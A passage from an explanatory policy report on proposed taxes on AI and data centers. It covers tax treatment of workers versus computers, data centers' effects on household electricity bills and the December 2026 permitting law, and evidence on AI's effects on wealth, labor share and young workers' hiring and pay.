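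| | Salary | Computers with bonus depreciation | Computers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 | $0 | $0 |
| Corporate tax saved | $22,607 | $21,000 | about $18,700 |
| Cost after tax | $85,044 | $79,000 | about $81,300 |

The worker costs about $6,000 more than the computers after tax. Ending bonus depreciation would close about $2,300 of that gap, and the payroll tax accounts for the rest. At a 3% discount rate, bonus depreciation would be worth only about $1,100, because waiting for a deduction costs less when interest rates are low.

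Even the payroll tax is only partly a penalty on hiring. It pays for Social Security and Medicare, which workers later benefit from, and employers may recover much of their share over time by paying lower wages. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* points out that the price of a machine also includes the wages of the people who designed and built it, and that engineers often pay higher tax rates than the workers their machines replace.

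### The estimates from before the 2025 law

Acemoglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on equipment and software in 2020. They calculated that taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of the return to labor in the 2010s. Most of this was payroll and income taxes, and the higher figure also included the welfare benefits that people lose when they find work. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s, and then to about 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous deductions accounted for about half of the decline before that law.

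In their model, the best rates would have been about 18% on labor and 27% on equipment and software, and switching to them would have raised employment by 4%. They emphasize "so-so automation," in which a machine replaces a worker but barely reduces costs. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* gives self-checkout machines as an example, but objects that the cashiers they replace can do other useful work.

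These results are sensitive to the assumptions. An earlier draft, which Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) summarized, put the best tax on labor at 9% and the gain in employment at 6.5%. The published version assumed that people would supply only 0.65% more capital if the share of the return they kept after tax rose by 1%. Eric Zwick, an economist who commented on the paper, cited estimates of 6% to 14%. Robert Hall, another economist, suggested that if capital responded without limit, the best tax on it would be about 10%, close to the actual rate at the time.

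Zwick also doubted that bonus depreciation had cost many jobs. He cited studies showing that firms and places that benefited more from it had higher total wages and unchanged or higher employment. One study found that firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones, which fits part of Warren's concern about who loses from automation.

The 2025 tax law changed which of these figures best describes taxes today. Bonus depreciation had been shrinking since 2023 and would have disappeared in 2027. Congress permanently restored the full deduction, which had helped bring the estimated tax on equipment down to 5%. But it also removed a real penalty on hiring. From 2022, companies had to spread their deductions for American research, including software developers' salaries, over five years. They can now deduct those salaries immediately.

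### Is an immediate deduction a tax break?

Adam Michel, the director of tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, argues that an immediate deduction treats equipment like wages. Suppose a company buys a $100,000 machine that produces $110,000 after a year and then wears out. Without taxes, the company earns 10%. With a 21% tax and an immediate deduction, the machine costs $79,000 after tax and brings in $86,900, so the company still earns 10%. The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost and taken 21% of the proceeds.

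Muresianu, who writes for the Tax Foundation, agrees and adds that the law still disadvantages many longer-lasting investments. Under the 2025 law, a data-center operator can deduct the full cost of its servers immediately but generally has to deduct the cost of the building over 39 years. Servers, though, are by far the largest cost of an AI data center.

Whether an immediate deduction for a machine counts as equal treatment depends on the tax system someone wants. Under a pure income tax, a company would deduct the cost only as the machine wore out, so an immediate deduction is a tax break. Under a consumption tax, the company would deduct the full cost at once. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* finds a bias toward capital by the income-tax standard and against it by the consumption-tax standard. Michel prefers the latter, since he would tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them.

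Borrowing weakens his argument under either standard. If the company in the example borrows $79,000 at 10% to buy the machine, it can also deduct $7,900 of interest, up to a legal limit that applies to large companies. That saves $1,659 in tax. The tax system thus makes a project profitable that would only break even without taxes. Many AI companies borrow to build data centers, so this matters more for AI than for a business that pays cash.

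Michel also says that labor and capital both face top federal tax rates of about 40%, counting taxes on both companies and their shareholders. But many shareholders don't owe the shareholder tax. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that American households and the nonprofits serving them directly held only 37% of corporate shares in 2018, and assumed that the rest faced no further tax. Both sets of figures can be correct, because Michel gives the highest rates the law can charge, while Acemoglu and colleagues estimate what investors actually pay on average.

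He is more consistent than many opponents of an AI tax, because he also wants to end special help for data centers, including property-tax breaks and energy credits. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centers is harder to judge. By Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning, no business should pay sales tax on its equipment, so the exemption is less of a problem than the tax many other businesses still pay.

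### Would an energy tax correct the tilt?

An energy tax would reduce the tax gap between workers and AI, but not by much at the rates lawmakers have proposed. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour comes to about $1,000 on $100,000 of AI computing, compared with $7,650 of employer payroll tax on a $100,000 salary. To match the payroll tax, Congress would have to charge about 7.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than four-fifths of the average industrial price of electricity.

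The payroll tax also changes the insurer example. If the clerks' $10,000 includes the employer's share of payroll tax, about $710 of it goes to the government and only $9,290 pays for their work. AI uses up $9,950 of equipment, power and other people's work. Without an energy tax, the insurer chooses AI to save itself $50, even though the clerks would use $660 less of the country's resources. A 1-cent tax corrects this by making the insurer choose the clerks.

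But the tax works only when the two methods cost the insurer almost the same. If AI cost $9,500, the 1-cent tax would raise that to about $9,600, and the insurer would still replace clerks whose work really costs $9,290. A higher tax would prevent more of these replacements, but it would also discourage AI that helps clerks work faster, as well as computing unrelated to anyone's job. And a supermarket could still replace cashiers with self-checkout machines that need hardly any computing from a data center.

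Acemoglu and colleagues proposed a more selective automation tax of about 10%, which would apply only to machines doing tasks where people still have an advantage. They estimated that it would raise employment by 1.1% if other taxes stayed the same. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who also commented on their paper, doubted that tax officials could identify those tasks, since one piece of software may replace some workers and help others. An electricity tax is much easier to collect because it doesn't make that distinction, but this also makes it a poor correction.

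For the most part, then, an energy tax would add a second distortion to the one the payroll tax already creates. Cutting the payroll tax would reduce the first directly and help workers whether a chatbot or a self-checkout machine threatened their jobs. But payroll taxes raise roughly $1.75 trillion a year, about 1,000 times what Salinas expects from her bill. If Congress used all of the bill's revenue to cut them, the combined tax on a $100,000 salary would fall from $15,300 to about $15,285.

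## Do data centers raise household power bills, and would a tax lower them?

Data centers have made power more expensive in some places, especially the mid-Atlantic states. National studies find smaller effects and differ on whether bills rose or fell. A tax on data-center electricity would barely lower anyone's bill unless the government gave the revenue to electricity customers. Congress instead passed a law, signed on December 3, 2026, that aims to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need.

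### The 267% figure

Warren's claim that utility bills near large data centers have risen 267% almost certainly comes from a Bloomberg analysis published in autumn 2025. Bloomberg measured the wholesale prices that utilities pay for power, and household bills have risen far less.

Wholesale power at some locations near data centers cost as much as 267% more than it had five years earlier, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported in Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). Bloomberg reviewed prices at tens of thousands of locations across the United States, using data from Grid Status, a company that tracks power markets. A blog summary, *Bloomberg Finds AI Data Centers Fueling America’s Energy Bill Crisis* (2025), says the 267% refers to a single month and that about 75% of the sites with the largest increases were within 50 miles of a dense cluster of data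 centers. Utilities don't necessarily pass wholesale increases on to consumers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring*.

The figure is therefore an extreme case, not an average for people who live near data centers. It also starts from a year when the pandemic had cut demand and natural gas was unusually cheap.

Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. Suppose a family paid 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with 2 cents going to wholesale power and the rest to power lines and the utility's other costs. If the wholesale price rose by 267%, to about 7.3 cents, and the utility passed on the whole increase, the family would pay about 18.3 cents, or 41% more. Many utilities buy power under long contracts, so one expensive month would raise the bill by less than that.

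The average American household electricity price rose about 6.5% between May 2024 and May 2025, from 16.41 to 17.47 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Axios' *Electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). The largest increase it lists was 36.3% in Maine, which has hardly any large data centers. In Pennsylvania, where companies are building many, average bills rose 13% in one year, according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026).

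### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center can raise bills by requiring new power plants and lines. *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes how utilities usually pay for these first and then recover the cost by raising prices for everyone in the region. Indiana Michigan Power expects to spend $17 billion over several years on plants to meet data-center demand, according to Warren's office. If a data center closes early, the remaining customers may have to finish paying for a plant they didn't need.

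A data center can also raise the price of power from existing plants. In many states, utilities buy power in a wholesale market, where the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every plant the price of the most expensive one it needs. If a region needs 1,000 megawatts and can get it all at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, utilities pay 3 cents. If a data center adds 100 megawatts of demand and the only plant left charges 5 cents, the price rises to 5 cents for all 1,100 megawatts. Households then pay more even though the data center has paid its own bill in full.

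Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, saw its main auction price rise from about $29 per megawatt per day to about $270 for the year that began in June 2025. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes about half of that increase to growth in demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to changes such as new market rules and plant retirements. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for the report. PJM's independent market monitor attributed a larger share to data centers, calculating that existing and expected ones accounted for $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion cost.

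A data center can lower bills by helping to pay costs that don't change with sales. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then data centers buy another 2 billion. If serving them adds $100 million a year to the utility's costs, the charge falls to about 9.2 cents. If it adds $400 million, the charge rises to about 11.7 cents. Bills are therefore more likely to fall where the grid has spare capacity and to rise where the utility must build a lot. An earlier study by E3, Beer and colleagues' consulting firm, found that Amazon data centers in four utility territories paid an average of $3.4 million more per site than they cost to serve.

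### What the studies found

The strongest evidence that data centers lowered bills comes from EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund. Comparing states is difficult because companies may choose places where power is already cheap, which would hide any price increase they caused. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimated how the price households paid per unit of electricity changed as data-center capacity grew, using a statistical method that accounts for companies' choice of location. The accompanying brief, *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), estimates that doubling data-center capacity lowered household prices by roughly 4% between 2015 and 2024.

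By contrast, *Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026) cites an MIT study of data centers that opened between 2010 and 2024. The study found that a new center raised average retail electricity prices by 2.7%, with increases of 2.1% for households and 4.2% for industrial customers. Beer and colleagues also mention a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in some counties after their first data center opened.

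The disputed amounts are small. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month at 17.47 cents each pays about $157. EPRI's 4% decrease would save it about $6 a month, while MIT's 2.1% increase would add about $3. The two percentages measure different things, since a doubling of capacity may involve many new centers.

Both studies end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect. Data centers used about 4.7% of American electricity that year, and a government study that Jones cites projects a share of 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030. Even if the grid absorbed the earlier growth cheaply, it may not be able to do the same with three or four times as much.

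Virginia, which has the world's largest data-center market, shows how past and future costs can differ. E3 worked on a study for the state's legislative auditor and found no sign that other customers had been subsidizing data centers. But in its December 2024 report, the auditor estimated that meeting the growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill from Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, by 2040.

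Data centers could also raise household bills in Texas. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated the effect of building all 371 data centers that companies had announced in the state, which would demand 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges the other 32%. With new gas plants allowed near the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. Companies often announce more data centers than they build, so the actual increase could be smaller.

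Local effects can be hard to detect in a utility's average price. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* compared prices at individual points on California's grid and found that a new data center raised the cost of local congestion by $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour, or about a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The system-wide part of the price is the same across California's grid at any given moment, so comparing places can't show whether data centers raised it for everyone.

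### What state averages cannot show

Some of Warren's critics rely on a much simpler comparison. Independent Women, a conservative advocacy group, answered her op-ed by citing the Institute for Energy Research's *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026). The institute, which favors free energy markets, found that electricity prices in 2025 averaged 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centers and 14.39 cents in the comparison group. The correlation between a state's number of data centers and its electricity price was −0.053, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

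This comparison counts against a literal reading of Warren's 267%. If data centers had more than tripled bills across large areas, the states with the most data centers would have noticeably higher prices. But the comparison can't show whether data centers raised prices by a smaller amount. Suppose companies chose states where power cost 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, and their demand pushed the price up to 14.4 cents, the same as everywhere else. The averages would match even though households in those states were paying 1.4 cents more than they would have without the data centers.

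State borders also don't match power markets, as USAFacts points out. A data center in Virginia can raise capacity prices in New Jersey because both states belong to PJM. That raises the comparison group's average and makes the difference between the groups look smaller. And counting data centers gives a small server building the same weight as a site that uses as much power as a city.

Independent Women also notes that prices rose by an average of 58% from 2015 to 2025 in the five states where electricity sales fell most, but by only 13% in the states where sales grew most. This fits the idea that growing sales spread fixed costs over more customers. But high prices could also have reduced sales, since expensive power drives factories away and encourages homeowners to install solar panels. In California, heavy spending by utilities on wildfire prevention raised prices independently of sales.

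### What a tax would do to bills

A tax on data centers' electricity doesn't by itself reduce anyone else's bill. The operator pays the government, while the utility still has to pay for the same lines and power plants. Bills fall only if the government gives the money to electricity customers or the tax reduces demand for power.

Neither Warren nor Salinas would give the money to electricity customers, although the loan guarantees for energy projects in Salinas's bill might eventually add to the power supply. The $1.76 billion a year that Salinas expects would come to about $13 per household if Congress divided it among all American households. Virginia has so many data centers that its $600 million would come to about $175 a year per household if the state returned all of it.

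The tax wouldn't lower bills much by reducing demand, either. Even if customers reacted strongly to higher prices, a 1-cent tax would cut AI use by only about 2%. In the Texas model, a 2% cut in data-center demand would save a household about 33 cents of the extra $16.40 a month, assuming costs fell in proportion. The savings could be larger where power is so short that a small cut in demand would let the grid operator avoid running its most expensive plant. In a region with plenty of power, losing a data center could raise bills, because the remaining customers would cover more of the fixed costs.

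Current tax designs also cover the power that companies generate themselves, so they offer no tax break for building power plants near data centers, which was the cheapest way to protect households in the Texas model. Exempting new plants would do more to hold down household bills, though many of those plants would burn gas.

Phenomenal World's essay proposes an excise tax on data centers, with the money going into a trust fund for the grid. The fund could pay for new power lines and relief on customers' bills. This would address Warren's complaint about power bills more directly than her own spending plan does.

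### Charging data centers for the grid

Regulators can also set electricity rates so that a data center pays for what it needs from the grid. In November 2025, Virginia's regulators approved a separate rate class for Dominion customers that need at least 25 megawatts. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires those customers to commit to 14 years of service. They must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 would therefore pay for 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 60 megawatts of generation. These minimum charges protect other customers if the AI boom ends and a data center sits half empty.

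Other states are doing something similar. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 special rates for large users that took effect between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them in the last two years. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need. Warren and Hawley warned that, without better data on the companies' energy use, nobody could check whether they were keeping the promise.

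Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a stricter bill in February. It would guarantee that data centers do not raise consumers' rates, according to Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026).

The Ratepayer Protection Act attracted more support because it required less. It set out a federal standard under which data centers needing at least 100 megawatts would pay the full extra cost of the generation, transmission and distribution they required, according to BTW Media. State regulators had to consider the standard but could reject it, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. In *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, Howland (2026) reported that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the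 states.

The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 on September 16, and CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026) linked the vote to growing pressure on lawmakers over the data-center boom. The next day, a Democratic senator blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote. On September 30, senators voted 57 to 43 to advance it, three short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats joined every Republican in favor, and Warren voted against it. Democrats dismissed the bill as political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026). Jones reports that opponents thought a standard the states could ignore wouldn't reliably protect households.

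### The December law

Congress soon passed a stronger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators had introduced in September, mainly to speed up permits for energy projects. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, the House followed in early December, and President Trump signed it on December 3, according to Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*. The Ratepayer Protection Act had still not become law.

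*Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) describes the data-center rules in the bill as introduced. A data center would pay both its share of the existing transmission network and the cost of any new transmission it needed. Federal policy had generally prevented utilities from charging for both. New centers of at least 20 megawatts would also pay for the extra generation, storage and local wiring they required, even if they stopped buying power. Regulators could charge large centers even more and use the excess to cut other customers' bills.

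| | Applies to | What a data center pays | Use of the money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas's tax | More than 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Five federal funds | In House committees |
| Virginia's rate class | Dominion customers needing at least 25 megawatts | Minimum charges for the capacity it reserves | The utility's costs | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | At least 100 megawatts | Full extra cost, if the state adopts the standard | Grid upgrades | Failed to advance in the Senate |
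| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as introduced | New centers of at least 20 megawatts for most extra costs | Extra costs and a share of existing transmission | Grid costs and lower charges for others | Signed December 3 |

*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under the new rules, $35 billion more than under the old ones. Both sums cover a decade, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). The extra $35 billion works out to $3.5 billion a year, about twice what Salinas expects her tax to raise. Utilities would have to use it to reduce other customers' transmission charges. If all of it went to households, each would save an average of about $26 a year, but businesses would get some of it.

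The White House expects the whole law to save households much more, up to $366 a year on power bills, according to EconoTimes' *Trump signs law to change US energy project permitting* (2026). Nearly all of that would have to come from building power plants and lines faster, which could take years to affect bills.

Charging data centers for their own costs is also harder where utilities buy power in a market. When a data center drives up the wholesale price, the extra money goes to every power plant in the region, so the cost can't be attributed to a single new plant or line. In the Texas model, higher wholesale prices caused more than two-thirds of the increase for households. Regulators could prevent much of that increase by requiring data centers to bring new power supplies with them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the law requires developers to supply their own power, according to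 ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026), but federal agencies still have to write the rules. Geman expects lobbying over what data centers will pay. One industry official told Harder that strict rules might lead companies to build their own power systems off the grid, in which case they wouldn't help pay for the grid.

### Which remedy fits which side

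Making data centers pay their own grid costs fits City Journal's position better than an energy tax does. A company that pays for the power line it needs gets the line in return, and it will still build if the data center is worth more than the full cost. The December law also speeds up energy projects, which the magazine had called for in May. Others who favor free markets or lighter regulation of technology have accepted the approach with reservations. Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute told Harder that he had "mild support" for it, though he worried about singling out one industry. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) backed the principle but proposed extending it to factories and other large users.

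Warren wants data centers to pay their grid costs as well as a tax. In December 2025, she and two colleagues wrote that the companies must pay more upfront for the energy and grid upgrades they need. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that she voted against advancing the permitting bill on November 9. The bill also limited environmental reviews and lawsuits, and many Democrats objected to those limits, so her vote doesn't show that she had changed her mind about grid costs.

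Warren's complaint about power bills supports charging data centers for grid costs more than her tax. If the new law works, she will have to justify the tax mainly by arguing that the public deserves a share of AI's gains and that people who lose their jobs need help.

The two remedies could still cost a data center the same amount. If regulators use their authority to charge data centers more than it costs to serve them, a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would equal the tax under Salinas's bill. City Journal would have as much reason to object to that surcharge as to the tax, but the surcharge would lower other customers' power bills.

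## Is AI concentrating wealth, and would wider use spread it?

AI has made the founders of AI companies and their investors much richer, and wider use would probably make them richer still. Wider use could also raise wages and give consumers cheap services, so City Journal may be right that the gains will spread while Warren is right that ownership is becoming more concentrated. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Companies in the United States and France are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, but nobody has established how much of the decline AI caused.

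Warren and City Journal disagree about three things that can move in different directions: the fortunes of AI company owners, workers' share of national income, and the pay and jobs of particular kinds of workers.

### Fortunes and who owns shares

The leading AI companies have risen in value very fast. Private investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later. They valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Someone who held 1% of Anthropic throughout those eleven months would have gained about $3.2 billion. Actual gains were somewhat smaller, because issuing new shares to raise money reduces the percentage that earlier shareholders own.

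Few Americans could share in those gains because the law generally limits investment in private companies to funds, firms, and people with high incomes or at least $1 million besides their home. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 let anyone buy its shares, but at a price that already reflected the earlier rise. A public offering spreads a company's future gains and losses more widely but leaves past gains with the founders, employees and early investors.

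Ownership of even publicly traded shares is very uneven. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest 1% of American households own about half of the shares and mutual funds that households hold, the richest 10% own nearly nine-tenths, and the poorer half own about 1%. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of these holdings, divided in proportion to current ownership, the richest 1% would gain about $370,000 per household and the poorer half about $150 per household.

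These figures leave out 401(k)s and other workplace retirement plans, which spread ownership more widely. In 2022, about 58% of American families owned some stock, counting retirement accounts. Most families therefore gain something when AI companies do well, though usually not much.

Rising share prices make wealth more concentrated even if every share rises by the same percentage. The richest 1% own about 31% of all household wealth but about half of the stock, so they would receive about half of the gains. The same would be true of a boom in oil or medicine. If AI were the bubble that Warren fears, its collapse would make wealth less concentrated but would also shrink ordinary people's retirement savings, so a fall in concentration wouldn't necessarily be good for workers.

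### Labor's share of income

Labor's share is the percentage of income that workers receive as wages and benefits, while the rest goes mainly to the owners of businesses and property. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

Other measures of labor's share give very different numbers. ITIF uses 57% for all national income. Michel writes in the Cato Institute article that labor's share has stayed around 70% for almost a century when economists measure it properly, and that real wages have risen more than 40% since the 1990s.

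Measures of labor's share differ partly in how they treat depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose as they age. Suppose a company produces $100 of output, pays $54 in wages, loses $16 to depreciation and keeps $30 in profit. Labor's share is 54% of output but 64% of what is left after depreciation. This matters for AI because chips become outdated within a few years. If companies spend more of their output replacing chips, labor's share of output falls even if profits don't rise.

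The low figure for 2025 doesn't show that AI has shifted income from workers to owners. By the bureau's measure, labor's share fell from roughly 63% in 2000 to roughly 57% by the mid-2010s, years before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed the decline on trade, older kinds of automation and the growing power of large companies, which could still be reducing labor's share.

AI could also lower labor's share of income without replacing anyone. If a chipmaker earned an extra $100 billion in profit, raising the country's income from $30 trillion to $30.1 trillion, a labor share of 57% would fall by about 0.2 percentage points even though no worker had lost any pay. To show that AI was shifting income away from workers, economists would need to find labor's share falling faster in industries that use AI heavily than in similar industries that don't.

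### Young American workers

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting some workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compares how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

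By June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had therefore fallen about 19% relative to the others, compared with 15% in the July 2025 data. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

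Companies created the gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers lost or left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in less exposed jobs. This fits poorly with Warren's description of companies laying off workers in AI's name. The drop in hiring also matters for her spending plans, because American unemployment insurance generally requires a work history. A graduate who never gets a first job would gain nothing from higher unemployment benefits but could benefit from an apprenticeship or a guaranteed job.

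Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used a sample of requests to Anthropic's Claude to study how people use AI in each occupation. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly used it to help with their own work. City Journal's hope that AI will make workers more valuable therefore seems more realistic where AI helps people work than where it does tasks for them.

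The study doesn't show that AI caused the gap. In firms observed since 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The difference shrank to about 9 points when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, and to 8 when they also accounted for interest rates and remote work. That last estimate is uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

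It is difficult to know whether the comparison should adjust for education. If employers want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the original comparison overstates AI's effect. But language models are particularly good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If AI reduces demand for graduates for that reason, comparing only occupations with similar numbers of graduates leaves out part of its effect.

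*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives several reasons to suspect that AI contributes to the gap anyway. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. Its persistence without those firms and occupations also makes the tax penalty on hiring software developers, which Congress removed in 2025, a less likely explanation. But some of the exposed occupations were already following a different trend before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

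### France and other countries

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, found a similar pattern. The researchers used government data on more than 1,500 occupations and had a language model rate how well AI could do the tasks in each. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed.

In France, permanent contracts are the standard form of stable employment. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The drop in the most exposed occupations amounted to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. The difference between the most and least exposed occupations was much smaller among older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches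 en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

Departures of young workers also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Suppose a company employs 100 young translators and replaces the 20 who leave each year. If departures fell by 23%, it would need only about 15 replacements, so hiring would also fall by 23% while the company still employed 100 translators. This could explain why total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

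The pattern doesn't show why people are staying. Translators may be holding on to their jobs because they fear AI has made new ones scarce, or because the whole economy is weak. Either way, a graduate looking for a first job is worse off than someone who already has one.

Similar results from several countries make purely American explanations less likely. Swedish researchers partly attributed young people's difficulty in finding work to generative AI, according to Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026). But interest rates rose sharply in both Europe and the United States, so they could also have contributed to the similar results. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

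Some evidence from firms is more encouraging. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French companies' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI between 2017 and 2020. Those adoptions predate ChatGPT, and a study of companies that adopted AI may miss job cuts at competitors that lost customers to them.

### The missing white-collar jobs

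In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

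The researchers attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring, as in the Stanford and French studies. But their method provides weaker evidence about the cause, because it compares the present with a forecast instead of comparing occupations that AI affects with similar ones that it doesn't. The whole shortfall would also disappear if the forecast overstated how fast white-collar employment would have grown without AI by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019.

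The timing also suggests that AI isn't the only cause. The decline began about five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies used generative AI for much of their work. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. A company that hired 500 people in 2021 and needed only 400 might have stopped hiring in 2023 whether or not it used AI.

Their figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI but show a smaller effect. In the year ending June 2026, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

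### Pay

Workers can lose income without losing their jobs, and researchers disagree about whether AI is reducing pay. In the ADP records, companies adjusted to AI mainly by changing how many people they employed, while employees' base pay changed little. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of what senior employees earn.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found nearly the opposite. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that real wage growth in the occupations with the heaviest AI use fell by 6.7% after 2023 relative to other occupations, with no detectable change in employment. Workers in the lowest-paid quarter lost 10.7%, while top earners had no significant loss. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million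 workers, or about $4,800 each.

If that is correct, it supports Warren more strongly than the hiring studies do, because companies would be keeping AI's gains while paying their lowest earners less. But low-wage workers got unusually large raises during the labor shortages after the pandemic. Their raises would have shrunk anyway as the shortages eased, so some of the loss attributed to AI could come from that slowdown. Service workers had the largest estimated loss, 24.3%, but their jobs often require them to be physically present, so AI is a less obvious explanation for them than it would be for translators or programmers.

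Neither study can show what will happen when AI is much more widely used. In *Workforce in motion*, a projection from the consulting firm McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect the economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But more than 70% of the jobs in declining occupations would be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, while about 60% of the growth would be in the two highest-paid fifths.

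In this projection, wider use of AI creates enough good jobs, but the workers who lose their old ones may not be able to get them. A clerk who could become a nurse would benefit, but most people couldn't make such a move easily. McKinsey estimates that about 11 million workers may need to change occupations and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certification.

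### Which workers AI helps most

Evidence from at least one workplace strongly supports City Journal's argument that AI spreads specialized knowledge. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. It had learned from past conversations which answers tended to solve customers' problems, and it suggested replies that agents could use or ignore.

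Agents with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved most. Agents with two months of experience who used AI did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. The most skilled agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

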